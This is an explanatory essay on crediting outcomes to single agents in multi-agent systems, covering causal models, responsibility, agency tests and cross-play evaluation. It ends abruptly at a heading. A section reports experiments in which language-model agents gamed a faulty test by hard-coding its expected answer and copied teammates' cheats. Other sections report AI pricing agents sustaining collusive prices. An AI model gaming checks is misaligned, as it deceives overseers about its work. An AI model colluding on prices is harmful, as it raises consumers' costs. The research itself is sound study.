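# Attributing outcomes to one agent when several agents act

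## What it means to credit an outcome to one agent

Attribution means linking an outcome to one of the people, organisations or machines whose actions led up to it. Doctors do it when they ask whether a patient's cancer came from smoking, courts when they divide damages between two negligent firms, and advertisers when they decide which of two adverts made the sale. Attribution has become more pressing in artificial intelligence as companies have programs work in teams, where one program's output is the next one's input. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), attributing an outcome to a single program is a matter of keeping records. When several programs are involved, investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of actions afterwards. Sometimes they will find no single point of failure, because a group can behave in ways that none of its members does alone.

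Crediting an outcome to one agent can be difficult even when only two agents act. Suppose agent A writes changes to a piece of software, and 20% of those changes contain an error. Agent B reviews every change before release and catches 90% of the errors. Out of 1,000 changes, 200 contain an error, B stops 180 of those, and the other 20 reach users. It is unclear which agent this 2% defect rate should be attributed to, because A wrote all the defects, B missed them, and either agent could have prevented them all by working flawlessly.

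### Agents, policies and the Markov game

An *agent* is a person or program that chooses actions based on what it observes. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, possibly at random. For example, A's policy produces an error one time in five. An agent's *environment* is everything outside it, so A and B are each part of the other's environment. The *joint policy* is the policies of all the agents taken together. A *run* is one recorded sequence of states and actions, here the history of a single change from A's first line of code to release or rejection. The *outcome* is whatever people care about at the end of the run, here whether a defect shipped.

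The usual mathematical model for this kind of situation is the *Markov game*. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 under the name "stochastic game", and in 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed it as a basis for programs that learn by trial and error. A Markov game has a set of states, a set of possible actions for each of n agents, a reward that each agent tries to maximise, and a rule for what happens next. If the current state is s and the agents take the actions a₁ to aₙ, then the next state s′ comes up with probability

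P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ).

The next state depends on all the agents' actions together. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the probability of a whole run as the probability of the opening state multiplied, at every step, by the probability of each agent's action under its policy and the probability of the state that followed. If a defect ships only when two agents each take a particular action, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, the probability that it ships is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. There is no way to tell from that product how much of it is due to each agent.

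In the single-agent version of the model, the *Markov decision process*, the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) includes only one action. Everything outside the agent is chance or physics. Littman calls this view "solipsistic" because any second agent can appear only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Credit is simpler to assign here because nobody else makes a choice, so the whole difference in results between the agent's policy and an alternative belongs to the agent.

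One can fit the author and the reviewer into this form by treating B as part of A's environment, which lets through a fixed one in ten of A's errors. If B then becomes careless and catches only half the errors, 10% of all changes ship with a defect, even though A's behavior hasn't changed. More generally, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the transition probabilities each agent faces depend on the other agents' policies, so they shift whenever the others learn, even if the underlying environment stays the same. Littman adds that a Markov decision process always has a policy that no other policy beats from any starting state, but many Markov games have no such policy, because how well a policy does depends on the opponent. It may therefore be impossible to say how good A is without specifying the reviewer.

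In the example, B reads the code without being told that it contains an error. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) covers such cases with a version of the model in which each agent receives only its own observations, builds up its own store of information from them, and acts on that information.

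### Replaying a run with one thing changed

A Markov game gives the probability of each run, but not what would have happened in a particular run if A or B had acted differently. Answering that requires a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that determines each variable from its causes and a noise term. Three equations are enough for the example, one each for E (an error by A), C (a catch by B) and D (a defect that ships). The noise terms U and V are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 that represent all the unrecorded reasons why A makes a mistake on one change and B on another.

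- E = 1 if U ≤ 0.2, otherwise 0
- C = 1 if E = 1 and V ≤ 0.9, otherwise 0
- D = 1 if E = 1 and C = 0, otherwise 0

An *intervention* replaces one equation with a chosen value and leaves the others unchanged. If we set C to 0 for every change, which amounts to abolishing review, defects ship 20% of the time. If we set E to 1, so that A always errs, they ship 10% of the time.

A *counterfactual* goes further by stating what would have happened in this same run had something been different. If a defect shipped in a run with U = 0.13 and V = 0.95, we keep those two numbers, change one equation, and solve again. Setting E to 0 prevents the defect. Returning E to 1 and setting C to 1 also prevents it. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the same method for long sequences of actions by many agents. They record the noise, replace one action, and use the equations to generate the rest of the run.

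These operations belong to a ladder of three rungs that the computer scientist Judea Pearl described. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends the ladder to strategic settings. The lowest rung covers associations, such as how often long changes turn out faulty. The second covers interventions and the third covers counterfactuals, and each step up requires stronger assumptions.

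The last step depends on a choice of model that release statistics may not be able to settle. Suppose that B missed an error in a date calculation, and we want to know whether B would also have missed an error if A had made one in the login code instead. If V measures B's alertness during that review, B would have missed any error. If each kind of error has its own noise term, B would probably have caught the login error. In both models B catches 90% of each kind of error, and both give the same 2%. As long as no change contains more than one error, we cannot tell the models apart from release statistics, however many we collect. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that this choice of model can strongly affect causal claims. In their own experiments they adopt one family of models, which excludes a certain type of implausible counterfactual.

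Hammond and colleagues stress that having several agents adds a difficulty, because the agents' strategies depend on one another as well as on the environment. If A's error rate doubled, B might start to read more carefully. The three equations leave out that possibility, so using them means choosing to hold B's strategy fixed when A's changes.

### Four claims that go by the name of credit

An *effect* claim compares what happens with what would happen under some other arrangement. If A's error rate were halved, shipped defects would fall from 2% to 1%. Halving the proportion of errors that B misses would do the same. Without B, the defect rate would rise to 20%, so B's reviewing lowers it by 18 percentage points. These claims can all be true because each has its own *baseline*, the alternative to which one compares the agent's action or presence. Compared with employing another author who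 also errs in 20% of changes, employing A has no effect.

A *cause* claim is about one run. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate the difference with a 2014 lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court found the general claim unproven for doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg but open to argument at 80 mg, and it rejected the individual claims of the two women whose cases served as tests. Dawid and Musio note that, in the individual question, everyone knows that the woman took the drug and that she fell ill, and only the relation between the two events is in doubt. They argue that one can study effects without counterfactuals but not individual causes, and that answers about individual causes keep a degree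 of arbitrariness which more data can reduce but, in general, not remove. Effects are the better guide to future interventions, as *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) remarks, while attribution helps people understand what has already happened.

In the example, A can cause a defect while making no difference to how many defects there are. For a defect that did ship, the replay shows that A's error was a *but-for cause*, an action without which the outcome would not have occurred. (Logicians and lawyers have subtler definitions for cases where this one gives the wrong answer.) This is true even if A's replacement would have had the same error rate. Conversely, B's reviewing makes an 18-point difference overall, yet it changed nothing in the four runs out of five where A made no error.

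B's miss is also a but-for cause of the defect, which is a problem for the third kind of claim, that an agent owns some *share* of the total. Correcting A removes 100% of the defects, and so does correcting B, so the two shares add up to 200%. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in medicine in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*. In the data they use from an earlier study, lung cancer occurred in 0.12% of workers who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 0.95% of those who only smoked, 0.67% of those exposed only to asbestos, and 4.51% of those with both exposures. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer and no hidden factor distorts the comparison, these rates imply that a worker with both exposures who has lung cancer had an 85% chance of avoiding it without smoking and a 79% chance of avoiding it without asbestos, which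 add up to 164%.

Their remedy is to choose a rule for dividing the credit in each possible causal story. If only one factor was active, it gets all the credit. If both were, each gets half, whether the disease needed the two together or either would have sufficed. If the worker would have fallen ill anyway, neither gets any. Averaging over the stories that fit the data gives smoking 51.77%, asbestos 45.57%, and the worker's background risk the remaining 2.66%. The same rule splits every shipped defect evenly between A and B, since a defect ships only when A makes an error and B misses it. The even split comes from the rule, so it would be the same whether A erred in 1% of changes or 90%. Other rules give different answers. Luo and colleagues note that many advertisers credit a sale to the last advert the customer clicked, and that convention would assign the whole 2% to B.

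*Responsibility* claims say who should answer for the outcome. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses of responsibility: being a cause, having tasks or duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. On their account, a person or institution must be a cause of an event to be liable or morally responsible for it, but being a cause is not enough. They also hold that an AI system can have tasks but not moral duties, because it cannot choose to act otherwise, or legal duties, because no legal system treats it as a person. If A and B are language models, then neither is morally or legally responsible for the 2%, and we have to look to whoever paired an author who errs that often with a reviewer who misses one error in ten. If they are people, responsibility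 depends largely on the terms they were hired on. A client who hired A for speed, knowing the error rate, and hired B to stop the errors may reasonably hold B to account for a defect that A wrote.

Courts sometimes assign responsibility even when the causal evidence is weak. Luo and colleagues cite *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, a 2011 British case about a cancer that followed both background and workplace exposure to asbestos. The workplace exposure had multiplied the risk by only about 1.18, which on the usual assumptions means a chance of roughly 15% that it made the difference. The Supreme Court still held the employer fully responsible, because the exposure had "materially increased the risk". This ruling is hard to reconcile with the idea that one must establish a cause before assigning responsibility. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for auditing groups of AI agents, is more cautious about assigning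 blame. It finds an agent culpable only if the agent's own certified conduct broke a registered duty. One reason is that colluders can make an innocent party a link in the causal chain. The paper proves that they cannot make an innocent party culpable in the same way, provided that the records capture every influence, auditors can re-run the system, and nobody steals the keys that sign the records.

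### What counts as an agent

Suppose the team replaces B with a fixed test script that also catches 90% of errors. The defect rate is still 2% and all three equations are unchanged, so we can't tell from them whether there are still two agents.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that exactly fits a pipe and blocks it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper's worked example is a mouse on ice, standing in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and one time in four the mouse slides the opposite way from the one it chose. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this, the mouse heads left. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually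 slides the wrong way, it aims away from the cheese. The test also requires that the mouse's choice stop depending on where the cheese is if that choice no longer affects where the mouse ends up. A system that meets both conditions is responding to the consequences of its actions, not just to changes in its surroundings.

An experimenter can apply the same test to A by telling it that B has left and that errors now go straight to users. A passes if it starts checking its work, and if news about the reviewer makes no difference to its behaviour once it learns that its changes will be discarded. A conscientious human programmer surely would pass. An author rewarded only for speed might ignore B's departure and still be an agent, so the experimenter has to vary a consequence that the author cares about. For programs the answer is less obvious. Kenton and colleagues deny that a typical policy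 from reinforcement learning is an agent once training has stopped, because it can no longer adapt. They say the agent is the policy together with the training process that shaped it. A language model is an in-between case because its parameters are fixed but its behaviour can change with its instructions. One would have to run the experiment to see whether the 20% changes.

A good way to test B is to swap the buttons, so that "reject" releases a change and "approve" blocks it. A reviewer who knows about the swap and wants working software will start approving faulty changes to block them, but the test script will keep rejecting whatever fails its tests. The script is like a thermostat wired to a heater that now cools. Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent by itself either. The script and the engineers who wrote it pass the button-swap test together, because the engineers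 would rewrite the script.

The script is therefore not an agent, and in the Markov game it moves from the list of actions into the rule P. It is still a cause, because switching it off raises defects from 2% to 20%, just as with B. Effect and cause claims apply to scripts, rocks and weather as readily as to agents. But the script cannot be held responsible for a defect, and it will not compensate when A becomes less careful.

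Kenton and colleagues also report a case, similar to that of A and B, where their method fails. When a human and a robot pursue exactly the same goal, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It would likewise merge an author and a reviewer who both want only defect-free software, and the answer to "whose 2%?" would be "the team's". Kenton and colleagues treat this as a flaw to repair in later work.

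In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also object that someone must label by hand which variables count as the mechanisms behind the others, and that the answer can only be yes or no. They instead score how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and a mouse that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. By the same formula, a reviewer who correctly judges 90% of sound changes and 90% of faulty ones would score 0.37. A test script with the same record would also score 0.37, because the formula measures only what a system does, not how it would adapt. This matters for assigning credit because an investigator often needs to know how B would have responded to a different A.

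Kenton and colleagues concede that their verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise this point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that judging whether a system is an agent requires first choosing its boundary, the causal variables, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adaptation, and that each choice is partly arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

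The objection has some force against a science of agency, but less against a theory of credit, where the investigator has to fix a boundary anyway. The noise term U shows why a boundary is needed. If A is a language model that picks its words using a random-number generator, an unlucky draw can put a bug in the code. That bug is A's error if the boundary includes the generator, but partly bad luck if the generator is outside it.

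## How an agent's results depend on the agents around it

When the reviewer in the example became careless, five times as many defects shipped, although A wrote exactly as before. To see why in general, take a Markov game with two agents and hold B's policy fixed. From A's side, B's choice is now one more random event. A faces an ordinary Markov decision process, the *induced single-agent problem*, whose transition rule averages over what B might do:

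P_B(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_B(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here a is A's action, b ranges over B's possible actions, π_B(b | s) is the probability that B picks b in state s, and P is the transition rule of the original game. A's expected rewards are also averages over B's actions, with the same weights. With more agents, the sum covers every combination of the others' actions.

The formula requires B's choice to depend only on the current state. If B is a reviewer who reads more carefully for a week after a bad release, B's choice also depends on past events, so the modeller has to add the time since the last bad release to the state.

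### The same author with two reviewers

When A makes an error, the sum has one term for B rejecting it, in which case nothing ships, and one for B approving it, in which case a defect ships. The induced probability that an error reaches users is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which gives the familiar 2%. If the reviewer is instead R, who catches only 50% of errors, the probability is 0.5, which gives 10%. Both figures measure A together with a reviewer, not A alone.

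A worse reviewer can also change how authors rank, so the ranking may depend on the reviewer. It wouldn't if a worse reviewer multiplied every author's defects by five. But suppose that a second author, F, errs in only 10% of changes, and that these errors are subtle, so B catches just 60% of them. R catches half of all errors, subtle or not.

| Author | Defect rate with B | Defect rate with R |
|---|---|---|
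| A | 2% | 10% |
| F | 4% | 5% |

Author A ships fewer defects than author F when B reviews their changes, but more when R does. If the two reviewers share the work, A ships fewer only when B reviews more than five of every seven changes.

The induced problem is enough to work out A's best policy for a given reviewer, B. It is less useful to an investigator, because B's lapses appear in it as chance events. To find out what B contributed, the investigator has to analyze the full game.

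### When the other agents learn

Suppose B catches 90% of A's first 500 errors, then becomes less attentive and catches 50% of the next 500. Overall, 300 of A's 1,000 errors reach users. This 30% average matches neither the 10% rate for the first 500 errors nor the 50% rate for the next 500. Researchers call this problem *non-stationarity*, meaning that the transition rule an agent faces changes while the agent is learning it.

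Non-stationarity matters a great deal for *Q-learning*, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for the long-run value of each action in each state. After it takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates one entry of the table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The number α sets how much weight new experience gets, δ sets how much the future counts, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. If the environment is fixed and the program explores enough, the estimates lead to the best policy. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) explains that this guarantee no longer holds when several Q-learners face one another. Each program's rewards depend on what the others are currently trying, so one program's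 experiments are noise in another's data. In the paper's simulations of two competing sellers, pairs of programs with one intermediate choice of learning parameters took 850,000 rounds on average to settle, and they settled only when both had almost stopped experimenting.

Once the programs had settled, the induced problem became useful again. Calvano and colleagues froze one seller's final strategy, solved the other's single-agent problem exactly, and compared the solution with what the program had learned. In runs with more exploration, both programs were playing a best response to each other in about half the sessions, and on average they gave up only 0.2% of the attainable payoff. An evaluator can freeze the other agents in a laboratory, but in a working market or a software team they keep learning, so an earlier score may not reflect how the agents behave now.

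### Testing an agent among strangers

One response is to report a *cross-play table* instead of a single score. The evaluator pairs every agent with every other agent and with a copy of itself, then records each result, as in the small table of authors and reviewers above. The results with copies are on the diagonal. An agent that does well there and badly elsewhere has probably learned habits that only its copies share.

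A table covers only the partners in it, and developers can tune an agent to suit them. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) therefore added unfamiliar partners. Developers trained a group of agents, the *focal population*, in a known environment. Evaluators then placed members of that group among a fixed *background population* that had played no part in the training, and measured the average reward per focal player. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that keeping the environment familiar isolates the effect of unfamiliar partners. Because the score is an average over the focal players, it can be attributed to the group, or to the method that trained it, but not to any one member.

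*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the Concordia Contest, the successor for language models. The agents haggled over fruit, agreed on a pub, organised a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages, and played the mini-games of a reality show. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the tested agent formed the majority and background characters the minority, while in "visitor" scenarios a single tested agent joined a group of unfamiliar agents with their own habits. Smith and colleagues chose these controlled mixtures so that they could attribute cooperative ability to the tested agent. All 25 teams had to build on the same small language model, Gemma 2, so differences in score could not come from differences in the underlying model.

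The average score in unfamiliar scenarios was 0.426, where 1 is the theoretical maximum. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline that Smith and colleagues call the rational agent. Several teams reported that their agents had scored markedly higher in the development phase, when they could practise with the partners and settings. The contest took place in 2024 with a model of nine billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026, but the drop in scores shows why the evaluators withheld some partners during development.

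Smith and colleagues also combined the many results into one ranking, first with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and then with three other methods. The same three agents came out on top each time, so the choice of method is less of a concern for the top places. Choosing the background characters still requires a judgement about whom an agent ought to get on with.

### When company changes conduct

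So far A has behaved the same way with every reviewer, and only the results have changed. Other agents can also change how an agent behaves, because in a team its observations include their work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each a single working session of a language model. Every agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so any correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told the agent to abort and explain if it could not finish the task as specified. An honest agent submitted correct code that failed the faulty test, or reported the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that, for example, recognised the test's input and returned the wrong answer it expected. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model,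 gpt-5.6-luna.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file of everyone's previous submissions, and 33% cheated in the first round (133 of 408). Teammates' actions couldn't have caused this increase, because the file was still empty and no teammate had done anything yet. Another experiment traced it to a sentence that the person who wrote the instructions had included only for the teams, telling them that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents who had an empty file and no such sentence, 4 cheated.

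Later, teammates affected whether an agent cheated. In the live teams, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures may exaggerate the effect, since a team in which somebody cheats early may have a problem that makes cheating more likely. An experiment avoided this bias by varying the number of accepted cheats in the file. In that experiment, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated with no accepted cheat in view, 96% with one, and 100% with three.

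Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy a teammate's cheat. The word "accepted" may work as permission, or the teammate's code may show them how to pass an impossible test. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, which suggests that permission matters. In a different experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers who then saw them cheated anyway, which suggests that seeing the code matters too.

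Vaid tested how far one agent's cheating could spread by building 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents stayed honest. The share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. Some of that gap may have other causes, because Vaid did not randomly assign which neighbours cheated, apart from the planted agent. The effect of warnings is easier to isolate because Vaid chose which networks received them. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% cheated after three rounds. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

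These results make it hard to infer a model's disposition from one agent's record. gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate ranged from zero to 100% with the same weights, so each rate describes the model in only one set of surroundings. Comparisons between models can also mislead, because gpt-4.1 looks at least as honest as gpt-5.6-terra until a teammate cheats. With no accepted cheat in view, 9% of gpt-4.1 agents and 17% of gpt-5.6-terra agents cheated, a gap of about six agents out of 78 that might be chance. With one accepted cheat in view, the figures were 86% and 58%.

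The team doesn't fully explain an agent's results either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. The surroundings explain why gpt-5.6-luna cheated more in one condition than in another, while differences between the models explain why Opus 5.5 did not cheat in the same condition. An investigator with only one team's log can't make either comparison. The ranking of the models may also depend on the set-up, since Vaid cites another group's finding that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

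An agent's behavior can also depend on agents it encountered earlier. Among agents that had first worked on a problem where they could see an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared (39% against 32%).

### Measuring one agent's influence on another

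Vaid changed what an agent saw a teammate do and counted how often its behaviour changed. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) turns the same idea into a number that a computer can calculate at every step. Take the action a that A chose, and look up the probabilities with which B now picks each response b. Then replace A's action with each of the others that A might have chosen, look up B's probabilities again, and average them according to how likely A was to choose each action. A's influence on B is the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

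influence = Σ_b p(b | a, s) · ln[ p(b | a, s) / p(b | s) ]

In this formula, p(b | a, s) is B's probability of response b given what A did, and p(b | s) is that probability averaged over A's possible actions. If B would respond the same way whatever A did, the influence is zero.

We can calculate how much the author, A, influences the reviewer, B. B rejects 90% of faulty changes and no sound ones, so it rejects 18% of changes overall. When A makes an error, the influence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.18) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.82), or about 1.24. When A writes a sound change, it is ln(1/0.82), or about 0.20. The average over A's work is 0.41. With R, who catches half the errors, the average is 0.19. A has less than half as much influence on R as on B, but A's errors do five times as much damage when R reviews them. The measure captures how strongly one agent's action changes another's, not how much it affects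 the outcome.

The method was designed as a training signal. A program receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus for influence, which encourages it to act in ways that others respond to. The basic version needs direct access to B's policy, which an investigator can seldom get for somebody else's software. It also assumes that influence runs one way, from agents that receive the bonus to agents that do not, so it does not cover two agents that shape each other's behaviour over time, as competing sellers do.

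### Prices that need more than one seller

Calvano and colleagues gave two Q-learning programs control of two competing sellers. In each round both chose a price from a list of 15, and each then saw its profit and the prices that both had charged. The programs had no instructions to cooperate, no way to communicate and no knowledge of the market. The paper measures the result with the *profit gain*:

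Δ = (π̄ − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π̄ is the average profit per seller, π_N is the profit under ordinary one-round competition, and π_M is the profit if the sellers acted as a single monopolist. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90.

To find out what kept prices up, the economists let the programs settle, then forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in the next round, in one example from a shared 1.78 to about 1.54. Both then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the seller's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% or 4%. Two further tests support the idea that the threat of retaliation kept prices up. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot retaliate, came close to competitive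 pricing. When the programs gave much less weight to future profits (δ of 0.35 instead of 0.95), the gain fell from about 0.85 to 0.16.

If retaliation holds the price up, neither seller can produce the outcome alone. It pays each seller to charge 1.78 only because the other would respond to a price cut. The strategies also varied so much between sessions that averaging them across programs produced almost no recognisable pattern, and Calvano and colleagues concluded that the strategies are "better studied in pairs".

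Later work supports the claim that an agent's results depend on its partner. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites experiments in which prices became competitive again when trained programs faced opponents they had not trained against. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) finds no collusion when one program explores and the other never does, but it also finds that owners who choose their programs' exploration rates for profit will end up with collusion.

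Researchers disagree more about whether high prices need threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes learning programs that have too little memory to punish anyone but still reach high prices because they explore too little. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes a statistical link that forms between two learners' estimates and keeps them cooperating although neither monitors the other. The resulting prices look just like those of a cartel that punishes cheats. The mechanism matters for attribution because a seller loses money by cutting its price when a rival's threat holds the price up, but would find that undercutting pays if it explored more when poor exploration is the cause. In the second case, each program's own failure to learn is part of the explanation. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes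 recent warnings against treating every high price as collusion, which in its narrower sense covers only prices that several firms' behaviour jointly sustains. The paper still uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) raises the more practical objection that there is little evidence of firms using Q-learning to set prices. Recent experiments use language models instead. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran pricing games with agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents, meaning agents instructed to maximise long-run profit, reached prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure was 10% when one of the two considered only short-run profit, and 7% when one had less data on its competitor's past prices. When a patient agent played against a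 Q-learning program that had stopped learning, it was only 2%. With more patient agents, the figure rose to 36% for three, then fell to 11% for four and 3% for five. A patient agent therefore has no fixed price level that is independent of the other agents in the market.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) provides something close to a full cross-play table. Four sellers competed in each market, and each ran the cheapest model from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), DeepSeek or OpenAI (GPT). The table shows profit gain averaged over 20 runs. In the diagonal cells, all four sellers use the same model. In the other cells, two sellers use one model and two use another.

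| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Claude | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| GPT | 0.35 | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.15 |

A low number can also result from high prices. In most of the markets with only GPT sellers, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left.

Along the Claude row, the result runs from 0.92 to slightly below zero depending on the partner. Lee nevertheless concludes from the diagonal that the tendency to collude is "a fixed characteristic of the model". The diagonal can't establish that, because moving from one entry to the next changes all four sellers at once. Lee's experiments do show narrower fixed habits, such as opening prices, which were 3.00 for every Gemini seller and 2.50 for every Claude seller in every run. Lee also finds that mixing models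 made no significant difference on average. Most of the differences between a mixed market and its single-model counterparts are uncertain, and none is significant after correcting for testing seven mixtures at once.

In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini started at the highest price and stopped cutting at the highest price, which raised prices across the market, but the other sellers priced a few cents below it and took its customers. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini responded to only 22% of new undercuts by lowering its own price. A regulator who looked for the seller with the largest profits would therefore miss Gemini, even though it had raised the market price.

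### Petrol stations in Germany

Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, find that adopting the software raised profit margins at stations with local competitors but not at those with a local monopoly. If the software had only improved predictions of demand or wholesale costs, monopolists would probably have benefited too.

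An earlier version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, compares three kinds of market with exactly two stations.

| Stations using pricing software | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| Neither | baseline |
| One | no change |
| Both | +3.2 cents per litre (about 38%) |

The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted the programs, which fits the idea that the programs needed time to learn. In those markets, a station also became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The published version extends the finding to markets with three stations, where margins rise only if all three adopt.

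The first station to adopt the software gains nothing from it, and the 3.2-cent rise comes only when the second adopts. The whole rise still can't be credited to the second station, because the other would have been second had they adopted in the opposite order. On these figures, removing the software from either station would eliminate the entire rise, just as correcting either A or B removes every defect. Crediting both stations in full would add up to 6.4 cents, twice the actual rise. Dividing the rise between them requires a further rule, such as the Shapley value.

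The economists could not observe who had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as the number of price changes per day and the speed of its response to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. Some stations in the "one" group may therefore belong in another row. Stations that adopt may also differ from those that don't, such as in the quality of their managers. To address this, they used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for a decision at headquarters, which should not depend on conditions at any single station.

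Lee's review of the field cites work by Brown and MacKay, who found that prices can rise for all sellers even when only some adopt faster pricing technology. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the German pattern arises because mismatched pricing methods cannot coordinate, citing their own experiment, which paired a language model with a Q-learning program. But the lone adopter in a German town faced a competitor whose prices were presumably set by people, and their experiment did not test that pairing.

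Missing data can make it unclear how many agents there are to credit. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), Clark and Ershov, two of the economists behind the petrol study, point out that nobody outside the industry knows whether competing stations use the same software. They want competition authorities to take a census. If two neighbouring stations rent the same vendor's program, and it uses data from both, the vendor may be coordinating prices that seem to be set by two separate agents.

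## What to hold fixed when asking what would have happened

The petrol station study could compare towns where stations had adopted pricing software with towns where they had not. An investigator looking at a single run has no comparison case and has to work out what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. The answer depends on what the investigator assumes the other agents would have done in that case.

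In an example run, A made a correct change and B approved it. The table gives three accounts of what would have happened if A had made an error instead.

| Held fixed | What B does | Chance that the defect ships |
|---|---|---|
| B's action | Approves, as in the recorded run | 1 |
| B's policy | Inspects the change and catches 90% of errors | 0.1 |
| Neither, because B has adapted to a careless A | Reads more closely and catches 96% of errors | 0.04 |

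Holding B's action fixed shows how much depended on A, given what B did. This makes sense if B approved the change without opening it, because B would have approved it whatever it contained, but it makes less sense if B approved the change because it was sound. Even so, people who train teams of learning programs often use this method, comparing one program's action with its alternatives while its teammates' actions stay the same.

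We hold B's policy fixed to find out what would have happened if A had made a single slip. B doesn't know about the slip in advance, and it interprets and responds to the change as it usually would. A traffic simulator holds the other cars' policies fixed if they brake when someone cuts them off, while one that replays the cars' recorded movements holds their actions fixed.

A manager deciding whether to keep a careless author needs the version in which B adapts, because B would review that author's work for months. Suppose the careless A errs in half of all changes. If B kept catching 90% of errors, the share of changes that ship with a defect would rise from 2% to 5%. If B adapts and catches 96%, the share is 0.5 × 0.04 = 2%, the same as before. By this measure A's carelessness does no harm, but the defect rate doesn't include the extra time B spends reviewing.

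### Regret when the opponent responds

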